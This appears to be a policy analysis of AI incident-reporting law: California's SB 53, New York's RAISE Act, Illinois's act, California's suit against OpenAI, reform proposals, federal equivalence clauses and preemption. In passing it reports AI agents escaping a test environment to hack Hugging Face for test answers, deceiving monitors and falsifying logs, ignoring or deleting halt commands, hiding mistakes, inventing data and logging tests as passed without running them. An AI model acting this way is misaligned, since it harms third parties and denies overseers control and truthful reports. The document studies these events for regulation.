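Other officials acted even though SB 53 did not apply. On 3 August, Iowa's Attorney General, Brenna Bird, announced that she was leading 15 states in demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents, unlike an incident report under SB 53.

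Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance. A public nuisance is conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, and the press accounts of the suit describe no claim under it.

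SB 53 could still matter, as one of the statutes whose breach makes a business practice "unlawful". The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to comply with its own internal policies. These allegations come close to breaches of SB 53's rules on misleading statements and published frameworks, though an internal policy isn't necessarily part of the published framework. A claim on either ground would not involve the duty to report.

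There are practical reasons to lead with the older laws. SB 53 gives the Attorney General a civil penalty and little else, while the suit asks for court orders to change how OpenAI tests its models, the return of money and the surrender of profits. It would also be uncomfortable to build a case on a missing incident report after Cal OES had said that none was due. The older laws aren't obviously more lucrative. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two named defendants would owe

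80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,

less than half the maximum for a single missed report under SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who relied on one.

The state says OpenAI recently admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had publicly disclosed. IBTimes UK cautions that these are the company's own reports and not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They are still the best evidence so far of how much SB 53's injury requirement leaves out. OpenAI reportedly described each event as a loss of control, and no one has reported that any of them injured a person. Requiring reports of such events without any injury wouldn't have overwhelmed Cal OES, which would have received fewer than two a week from OpenAI even if all 80 had happened in one year.

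The state complains that it has had to fight for details. It says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages about selected incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". If Bonta proves that at trial, he will establish much of what the deception category requires, but months after any deadline for a report.

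OpenAI says it has cooperated. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major developers have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. OpenAI also says it notified the affected organizations (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The objection to being singled out has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have admitted to intrusions by their own models. But the state's case rests largely on what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring, and other companies' intrusions don't answer that charge. The nonprofit groups, which sued under the Unfair Competition Law in the same month, named Anthropic, Google, Meta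 and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

The nuisance claim looks harder to win. According to IBTimes UK, the argument is that unsafe testing could harm others more than it benefits society. The state will have to persuade a judge that attacks on a limited number of organizations endangered the general public. No court had ruled on either claim by mid-November.

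## Proposals to widen the reporting duty, and who can change it

After the Hugging Face intrusion, Governor Newsom's office defended SB 53 as a law designed to be updated. The law's annual review covers only the definitions that determine which companies must comply. Only the legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident. By November 2026, OpenAI, outside researchers and the governor's advisers had proposed ways to widen the law.

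### Who can change the definition

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This duty doesn't cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" or "catastrophic risk". When Governor Newsom signed the bill, he announced that the department would recommend "appropriate updates to the law" (Governor of California, 2025), which is broader than what the text requires.

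Changing the three definitions would change which companies must report, but not which incidents. If legislators lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, more companies would have to report the same four kinds of incident. OpenAI was presumably already covered in July, so changing these definitions would not have made the intrusion reportable.

The department could still clarify whether a model partway through training counts as a frontier model. Its recommendations must follow any federal definition, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. It is also free to comment on the incident definition, but it stopped accepting public comments on 1 June 2026, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach.

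Cal OES can't change the incident definition, because its only rulemaking power is to designate equivalent federal rules. The governor can't amend the law alone either. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued on 18 September, directs state agencies to recommend amendments but creates no new duty for developers.

A change in California therefore needs a bill. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A bill that passes in the ordinary way in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of each chamber voted for it as an urgent measure.

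New York's DFS office can do more, because it may adopt rules to carry out the RAISE Act and so can define terms the legislature left undefined. For example, a rule could provide that deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" whenever a model falsifies monitoring records while it has unauthorized internet access. If the act and that rule had been in force in July, the faked logs would probably have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable. The office couldn't adopt a rule that a loss of control counts when nobody is hurt, because the act requires death or bodily injury and a rule can't contradict the statute.

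The office might avoid that limit by creating a separate duty, such as a quarterly list of containment failures, under its power to "consider" further reporting requirements. A developer that challenged such a rule would probably cite Boreali v. Axelrod (1987), in which New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to agree on their own. New York's legislature passed a broad definition of a safety incident in 2025 and replaced it in March 2026, so a rule that restored the old definition's list would look like an attempt to overrule the legislature. A modest list would have a better chance, since the legislature contemplated further reporting.

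### OpenAI's request

OpenAI published its request on 21 August 2026, in the last days of California's legislative session. The Next Web described it as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls.

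As OpenAI worded it, this is a duty to monitor for incidents but not to report them. It would not by itself have made the Hugging Face intrusion reportable, because the event would still have had to fit one of the four existing categories. It might have helped OpenAI notice the attack sooner, and because SB 53's 15-day deadline runs from discovery, any required report would then have been due earlier.

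Legislators could fix this by making OpenAI's description a fifth kind of critical safety incident. The intrusion would easily fit, since the agents got past Hugging Face's security and were looking for test answers that weren't public. Because the description uses the word "could", nobody would have to prove damage.

Even as a reporting trigger, OpenAI's wording would leave gaps. It covers only models in training or evaluation, so it would not cover an agent that broke into a supplier's network while doing ordinary work inside the company. It protects only third parties, so it would not cover an agent that disabled its own developer's monitoring. It also requires a threat to confidential information, so it might not cover an agent that took over another company's servers just to use their computing power.

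On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for a simpler requirement that AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. It would cover the intrusion regardless of what the agent was doing at the time or trying to achieve.

### Reporting before anyone is hurt

Arnold and Llerena would go further. They would make model theft and loss of control of a model reportable even without harm, and they would no longer require either loss of control or deception for an event to be reportable. They think the test should be whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three signs of this: the information is unexpected, it points to advanced capabilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or it reveals a failure of safety or security.

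The Hugging Face intrusion would have been reportable on any of these grounds. So would a discovery during testing that a model can plan a nerve agent attack unaided, even if nobody outside the company had ever used the model. SB 53 has no category for such a discovery, although the fifth category the committee proposed in July 2025 might have covered it.

This test is weak because a company has to guess what would surprise the government. Two honest developers could find the same behaviour in their models, and one might report it while the other considered it already known. It would be hard to justify a $1 million fine for guessing wrong. Arnold and Llerena propose giving an agency narrow power to refine the list by regulation, which would also let it drop events that have become routine. California would have to create that power. A sensible bill would probably make theft and loss of control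 reportable in the statute itself and leave the vaguer test to regulation.

Arnold and Llerena would also ask for much more detail than the four items SB 53 requires. For the July intrusion, they want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, whether the instructions put the agents under strong pressure to cheat, and whether earlier incidents should have warned OpenAI. The answers matter because an agent that escapes a poorly secured environment is much less alarming than one that breaks out of a well-secured one. An agency might not know which questions to ask until after an incident, so they also want it to have investigative powers.

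In the Carnegie Endowment's November report, Ziosi and others treat SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. Legislators could meet their call for enough information about serious incidents by requiring longer reports on the same four kinds of event or short reports on more kinds. Only adding more kinds of event would have made the Hugging Face intrusion clearly reportable. The report's summary doesn't choose between the two approaches.

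### The governor's recommendations

Newsom's order of 18 September asked the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to advise on updating the definition of critical safety incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* gives the Hugging Face attack as an example. Advocates of tighter regulation had wanted a lower threshold for the same reason, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

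Four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, advised on the agency's report, which came out on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists the recommendation to expand incident reporting alongside proposals for mandatory safety standards, independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes an 85-page report that recommends extending disclosure rules to loss-of-control events such as the one at Hugging Face. If legislators adopt that recommendation, a repeat of the July intrusion would be reportable.

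The advisers would also cut the ordinary deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. Under that deadline, OpenAI's report on the July intrusion would have been due no later than 23 July. California's deadline would be shorter than the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, so Cal OES would often be the first office to hear of an incident.

Arnold and Llerena, by contrast, think reports of events like this one could wait. The two positions are compatible if the 48-hour report stays as short as it is now and the fuller account gets a later deadline.

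The wording will matter more than the deadline. The smallest edit would strike "causing death or bodily injury" from the loss-of-control category. That would have made the intrusion reportable, but it would leave "loss of control" undefined, and those words are now the main thing keeping trivial events out. Without them, a company might have to report an agent that ignored a stop command for ninety seconds and harmed nothing. A better bill would add a minimum threshold, for example that the model reached a system it had no permission to use, or that staff tried and failed to stop it.

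The table below tests each proposal on three events: the Hugging Face intrusion, a theft of weights that hurts nobody, and a coding agent that logs a test as passed without running it. Most people would probably want the intrusion and the theft reported, and very few would want a report about the coding agent.

| Text or proposal | Hugging Face intrusion | Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Test falsely logged as passed |
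|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as it stands | Unclear, though Cal OES said no | No | Probably not |
| July 2025 draft of SB 53 | Almost certainly | Yes | Arguably |
| OpenAI's request, if findings had to be reported | Yes | No | No |
| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Governor's recommendations | Yes, if the bill follows them | Depends on the bill | Probably not |
| Striking the five words | Yes | No | No |

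Newsom's term ends in January, so his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, would sign or veto any 2027 bill. Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", CalMatters reported, but he didn't define full reporting. Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, is leaving for Congress and has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there.

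On 4 September, Wiener joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who carried the New York and Illinois bills respectively, in asking the laboratories to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. According to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), they said the pact would not replace government action, but they expected the technology to move faster than governments could. Their concern about speed is justified for incident reporting, because even an ordinary bill that passes easily in 2027 would come almost 18 months after the intrusion.

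### Whether the state would get too many reports

The oldest objection to widening the duty is that useful reports would get lost among the rest. How serious that problem would be depends on which condition for reporting legislators remove.

Removing the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category probably wouldn't overwhelm the state with reports, even counting the roughly 80 events that California's Attorney General attributes to OpenAI. Anthropic found three break-ins in its own test logs, or about one per 47,000 logs. That rate is only a rough guide, since the search covered one company's tests and may have missed other kinds of failure.

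If legislators removed the "materially increased catastrophic risk" condition for deception, as in the July 2025 draft, developers might have to report a great deal of everyday dishonesty. METR had seen routine cheating. According to TheWrap, OpenAI published six incident reports two days before Newsom's order, including cases of agents covering up mistakes and presenting invented data as fact. It would be better to replace the condition with something easier to check, such as whether the model hid an action that the developer had forbidden.

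Vague terms could also delay a wider duty for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) critiques a federal proposal that uses the phrase "critical safety incident" and compares the proposal with the federal cyber incident reporting law of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The institute also points out that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control. These problems are a good reason to put a usable minimum definition in the statute, even if an agency refines it later.

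### Cost, and OpenAI's motives

Finding an incident is expensive for a developer, but reporting it afterwards costs little because the form is short. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), OpenAI has said that stronger security for training and testing its models took "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

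That is why some people suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells tools for controlling AI systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposed rules could become a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in a 2025 letter to Newsom, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young ones often couldn't. The Next Web also cites a Business Insider reporter's more cynical reading, that OpenAI gets to advertise how dangerous its unreleased models are and then take credit for slowing them down.

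The suspicion is reasonable, but it counts against only part of the proposal. Reporting would add little to the costs of a start-up that can pay for a frontier training run, but constant monitoring of every training run could be a real burden for a developer with little revenue. Legislators could require all frontier developers to report incidents and only the large ones to monitor training runs. SB 53 already limits its requirement to publish frameworks to large frontier developers. Kimura said that the rules might both help OpenAI and be necessary. Nathan Calvin, who has criticized how OpenAI behaved while SB 53 was before the legislature, welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

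### Whether the reports would create new dangers

More reports would also leave the state holding more sensitive documents. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A detailed report of that escape, filed within 48 hours, might reach Cal OES before anyone had fixed the flaw, and a state portal holding several such reports would be an attractive target for hackers.

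The present form avoids most of this risk, because a "short and plain statement" can mention a flaw without explaining how to exploit it. The risk would grow if the law also required the full accounts that Arnold and Llerena want. They accept the need for clear confidentiality rules, but they also want governments to warn companies that use the vulnerable software. A later deadline for the technical details would help with both aims, since the software's maker could fix the flaw first.

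Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that few systems succeed at both learning from incidents and holding companies responsible, because fear of punishment makes people less willing to report. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

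SB 53 already mixes the two purposes, since officials may use a report against the company that filed it. This does limited harm while the law covers mainly injuries, which a company would struggle to hide. Near misses are easier to hide. If a developer finds that its agent has entered someone else's network, but the agent did no damage and the owner hasn't complained, the developer can often keep quiet without anyone noticing. To encourage reports of such cases, legislators could bar the state from using a prompt and honest near-miss report as evidence against the developer, while keeping the fine for failing to report. The November recommendations would instead combine wider reporting with a power to shut models down. That may be right for public safety, but it gives a company another reason to decide that an incident fell just short of the definition.

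## Complying with a federal rule instead of the state one

A developer can meet its reporting duty in California or New York by following a federal standard that the state office has approved instead of the state's own rules. Neither state appears to have approved one as of mid-November 2026, and none of the obvious candidates qualifies. If a suitable standard appears, a state office could accept it without a vote of the legislature.

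### California's clause, step by step

The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the signed text of SB 53, covers compliance through a federal rule in section 22757.13(h) to (j), the same section as the reporting duty. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". Because of the word "may", Cal OES never has to designate anything, and a developer that already reports to a federal agency can't require it to.

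To judge equivalence, Cal OES compares a federal standard with the whole section, including the 24-hour rule for emergencies and the 15-day deadline. A federal standard with a 10-day deadline and no emergency rule would be stricter in one respect and weaker in another, and the clause has no method for weighing the two. The word "substantially" lets Cal OES overlook small gaps, but a missing emergency rule is probably too big a gap.

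Next, the developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to follow the designated document. The law then treats the developer as complying with the section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard. The declaration covers both the ordinary report and the 24-hour disclosure, but not the summaries of internal-use risk or the published frameworks, which a different section requires.

A developer that has made the declaration and then fails to meet the federal standard violates SB 53. For example, if the designated document required a short notice within 7 days and a full account within 60, a developer that sent only the notice would violate SB 53, even though California's own rules make any follow-up optional.

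It is less clear whether every such violation carries a fine. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report an incident or to transmit a required document, and failing to submit an account of an incident probably qualifies. If the developer broke a federal rule about preserving its logs, the penalty clause wouldn't obviously apply. The breach would still be a violation, and a covered employee who disclosed it would be protected from retaliation.

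The developer can withdraw its declaration at any time without notice. If it discovered an incident on 1 March, its 7-day notice would be due on 8 March. On 7 March it could withdraw and claim the ordinary state deadline of 16 March. A court might object, but nothing in the text forbids this.

Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal document stops meeting the conditions, but the law sets no deadline for this and doesn't require anyone to check. Federal agencies can rewrite guidance quickly, whereas Cal OES would have to repeal a regulation to revoke the designation. If an agency weakened its guidance, developers could follow the weaker version and remain in compliance until Cal OES acted.

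### What California could lose and gain

Under the clause, the federal document "does not need to require critical safety incident reporting to the State of California". Cal OES would then learn of an incident only if a federal agency, the developer or a member of the public chose to report it to the office. If the number of incidents in Cal OES's annual report fell from four to zero, legislators couldn't tell whether developers had become safer or had started reporting to the federal government instead. The Attorney General would have to enforce the federal standard without routinely seeing the reports filed under it.

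The clause doesn't name a federal recipient, so guidance that told developers to report to an industry clearinghouse might technically qualify, although it would be hard to call that equivalent to reporting to a government office.

A voluntary federal document can also become enforceable. For example, a federal agency might publish guidance that developers "should" report any loss of control within 7 days, whether or not anyone is hurt. No federal official could punish a company for ignoring it. But if Cal OES designated the guidance and a company declared that it would comply, ignoring the guidance would violate California law.

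This gain is probably smaller than it looks, because a developer that can choose between California's narrow list and broader federal guidance has little reason to choose the guidance unless it already planned to follow it. But if the federal rule is mandatory, the developer has to file the federal report anyway, and the declaration saves it from filing a second one.

### New York and Illinois

New York's clause follows California's closely but adds a copying requirement. Under the New York State Senate's text, a developer that relies on a federal standard must send the DFS office a copy of every critical safety incident report the standard requires, at the same time as it sends the report to federal authorities. The office can therefore still review and count these reports and pass them to the Attorney General. It would not receive a report of an event that the federal standard leaves out.

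New York also measures equivalence against its own 72-hour deadline. A federal rule with a 10-day deadline could qualify in California but would be hard to call equivalent in New York, so a company might be able to follow the federal rule instead of the state one only in California.

Illinois has a similar clause, which its drafters called "interoperability". Unlike the California and New York clauses, it applies only if the federal document also requires independent audits at least as rigorous as those in the Illinois act (Dharia and Borgia, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

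| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the office designate a document that qualifies? | No | No | Yes |
| How does it designate one? | By regulation | By regulation | On its website |
| Which state duties can the federal standard replace? | Incident reports | Incident reports | Any duty in the act that the standard matches |
| Which ordinary deadline is the benchmark? | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
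| Must the standard require outside audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Must the developer copy its reports to the state? | No | Yes, at the same time | No |

The Illinois column uses the version of the bill sent to a final vote, and Morrison Foerster's summary of the signed act agrees with it on designation, audits and scope. That version says the agency "shall" designate a federal document, but the agency can't designate one that doesn't exist. If one did exist, Illinois would give up the most, because a developer could replace its state framework and audits as well as its incident reports. That may be why the drafters insisted on federal audits.

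The Illinois General Assembly's text is also unclear about when a developer's protection ends. In California and New York, protection ends when the office revokes the designation. The Illinois text mentions only the developer's own withdrawal, and requires the agency to update its website if a document no longer qualifies. A company could argue that it remained protected, though a court would probably hold that a document taken off the list is no longer designated.

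### Whether any federal document qualifies

In August 2026, the Cal OES reporting page did not name a designated federal standard or explain how to declare an intent to follow one. That isn't conclusive, because a designation would be a regulation and might not appear on that page. Better evidence is that Cal OES could not properly designate any of the candidate standards. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027.

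The closest thing to a federal reporting rule is the one that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is writing under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, but the review was still pending and the rule was not in force on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026). The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

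The proposed rule would easily pass the test on timing. A company would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it had occurred, as in New York. It would also have to update its report as new information emerged, which no state requires.

The trouble is the kind of event it covers. According to the National Law Review, the company must experience something that "actually jeopardizes" its information or information systems, and the effect must be substantial. The results for some familiar cases are uneven:

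- A theft of a model's complete weights would very likely be reportable, even if nobody was hurt. Here CIRCIA is stricter than SB 53.
- A nerve agent release that killed 60 people with a model's expert help would not be reportable, because nobody attacked a computer system.
- The robotic arm that broke a technician's wrist is doubtful. The agent did tamper with the developer's software, but the developer was running the agent itself.
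- The Hugging Face intrusion would have been Hugging Face's incident to report, if the rule covered that company. OpenAI would have had to report only if the agents had also jeopardized OpenAI's own systems.

A rule that misses a mass poisoning isn't substantially equivalent to one written largely to address mass poisonings. CIRCIA's purpose probably disqualifies it too. Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) describes its aim as helping the government see threats to critical infrastructure, and cites CISA's estimate that it would cover about 316,000 organizations. Catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, always involves a frontier model. One could argue that CIRCIA would help detect a model's unsupervised cyberattack, but that seems to be a side effect of its breadth.

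Developers' agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, have a relevant purpose but the wrong form. The National Institute of Standards and Technology announced in August 2024 that the center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, would get access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. An agreement with one company is not a law, a regulation or, in the ordinary sense, a guidance document. Giving the center access for testing is also different from having a duty to report safety incidents.

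Legislators can write a law so that such agreements count. A different bill, from the Illinois General Assembly, would let a developer satisfy one of its duties by entering into a qualifying agreement with a federal agency or by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 has no such provision. If the center published guidance on when and how developers should report incidents, that guidance would be a much stronger candidate for replacing the state rule than its agreements are.

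A federal contract can also affect the state duty. Under Section 5, SB 53 doesn't apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. If a defense contract forbade a company to tell anyone outside the project about an incident, the company could argue that it owed Cal OES no report. This exception has no equivalence test and requires no declaration, so Cal OES might never know that a company had relied on it. The RAISE Act has no matching clause.

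The newest candidate for such a federal rule is the accord that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026).

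California accepts guidance, so the accord's voluntary status doesn't disqualify it. But unless its terms go further than those accounts suggest, the accord provides for an auditor and a board committee without setting a standard for reporting incidents, which leaves Cal OES nothing to compare with the 15-day and 24-hour rules. A set of company promises also may not be a "guidance document". If the administration later issued reporting guidance under the accord, Cal OES could consider that guidance separately, and a company that declared it would follow the guidance could then be sued in California for breaking it.

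### One report for everyone, or fewer reports

The argument for these clauses is that a developer shouldn't have to report the same incident several times. Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and use them to injure someone. A developer subject to all three state laws and to CIRCIA as proposed would have to report to CISA, Cal OES, the DFS office and two offices in Illinois. If all three states accepted a single federal standard, it would file one report and send a copy to New York. A federal agency with investigative powers might also do more with the report than Cal OES could.

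The clauses also fit what the states say they want. In the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*, Governor Pritzker said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation". A state that sees its law as a substitute for a missing federal one has good reason to defer to a federal law once one passes.

Federal officials face the same complaint about duplicate reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The National Law Review describes CISA's main way of avoiding duplicates, which is to exempt companies if they report to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. CISA still gets the information without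 a second report. New York's rule on copies similarly gives the state the information, but California's clause does not.

A weak federal standard could leave the state duty on the books but with little effect. The equivalence requirement is a real obstacle to this, but it depends on Cal OES's judgment of what is "substantially" equivalent. Suppose a federal rule used SB 53's wording for stolen weights, catastrophic harm and loss of control but omitted deception, the only category that does not require harm. Cal OES might decide that three of the four categories were close enough. A developer that followed the federal rule would then owe California no report about a model that had been falsifying its logs. Cal OES would be wrong to approve such a rule, and opponents could ask a court to strike down the regulation approving it, but a lawsuit would take time.

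A federal rule also only has to be as strict as the state law to count as equivalent. One that did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion could still qualify today, because Cal OES says SB 53 did not cover it either. If legislators adopt the November recommendations, which include a 48-hour deadline and a wider loss-of-control category, federal standards will have to match them, and Cal OES would have to revoke the earlier designation of any that did not.

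The loss of information is the more likely harm because it would happen even if the federal standard were as strict as California's. Legislators could prevent it by adding New York's sentence on copies to the next bill that amends SB 53, which would require developers to send only one more email.

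## Federal attempts to override the state laws

California and New York can each choose to accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own. Congress could remove that choice by passing a law that overrides SB 53 and the RAISE Act (preemption). As of 1 December 2026, it had not done so, and the Trump administration's attempts to override the acts without Congress had not led to a court ruling against either one.

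### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and a federal law can displace a state one in three ways:

- Congress expressly forbids the states to regulate something;
- the two laws conflict, because a company can't obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do;
- Congress regulates a field so thoroughly that it leaves the states no room, as it has with radiation safety at nuclear power plants.

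Federal and state duties to report incidents rarely conflict, because a developer can file both reports. If Congress required a federal report within seven days and said nothing about the states, California's 15-day rule would still apply. A conflict could arise if Congress forbade developers to tell anyone but a federal agency about an unrepaired software flaw, and a developer couldn't describe an incident to Cal OES without mentioning such a flaw. Congress has passed no law on frontier model safety that covers the subject so fully that it leaves no room for state law.

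All three ways require a federal law, meaning a statute, a treaty or a regulation that an agency adopts under powers Congress gave it. An executive order instructs federal agencies. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush couldn't use a memorandum to make Texas courts set aside their own procedural rules and carry out an international court's judgment. A president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but the state's law stays in force unless a court blocks it. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had praised the administration's plan for legislation, also said that Congress is where preemption authority "ultimately lies", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

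A clause in SB 53 makes it inapplicable to the extent that federal law preempts it, but this changes little because preemption would have that effect anyway. SB 53 also restricts cities and counties in much the same way that the industry wants Congress to restrict California. It overrides any rule they have adopted since 1 January 2025 specifically on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, therefore can't make them report incidents to the city as well.

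### Two failed bans in 2025

The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that House Republicans put into the 2025 budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems. In June, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) warned that both the House and Senate versions would curb measures like New York's RAISE bill. The moratorium included no federal reporting duty, so nobody would have had to report an incident to any government under an AI law.

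Senators first cut the ban to five years as a compromise. On 1 July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it altogether.

A moratorium that did not replace state laws with federal rules may also have been constitutionally vulnerable. In Murphy v. NCAA (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress can regulate people and companies but cannot give orders to state legislatures. Supporters could have argued that the moratorium gave AI companies a right to be free of state rules, but that argument is easier to make for a bill that also regulates the companies.

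In November 2025, President Trump urged House Republicans to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill, as Common Dreams reported in *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). That attempt also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

### The December 2025 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order* (2025) describes its aim as "a minimally burdensome national policy framework" for AI. The order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives four federal agencies or departments something to do:

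- the Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws;
- the Commerce Department must publish a list of state AI laws that it considers onerous;
- Commerce must also deny some federal broadband money to states that have such laws;
- the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state AI laws;
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

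The instructions for the Commerce list mention laws that make developers disclose or report information in a way that violates the First Amendment. An official opposed to SB 53 could argue that its incident reporting requirement fits that description. An FCC standard would be a more direct threat, because a valid federal regulation can preempt state law. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and it is hard to see how that extends to an agent that deletes a halt command inside its developer's laboratory.

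### What the order produced

The order's clearest result concerned a different kind of law, Colorado's 2024 act on discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over the act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced it with a version based on notices to consumers. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 29 November 2026) recounts this in its account of the order's first year.

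That article describes no suit over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It is not a complete record of the task force's cases and doesn't discuss the Commerce list, so officials may have listed either law or threatened to sue over it. It leaves open whether the task force or the FTC's theory will lead to a court ruling, so neither had done so by late November.

The administration has criticized New York's law, at least in general terms. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration defended its plans for legislation by pointing to the danger of "woke" state laws such as Colorado's and the RAISE Act. The label fits the RAISE Act poorly, since that law deals with mass casualties and stolen model weights.

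On 1 July 2026 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only be the agency's interpretation of the law, and a court could disagree. The theory also has little to do with incident reports. A state law that forced a model to give inaccurate answers might arguably make its developer deceive customers, but a confidential report to Cal OES does not change a model's answers.

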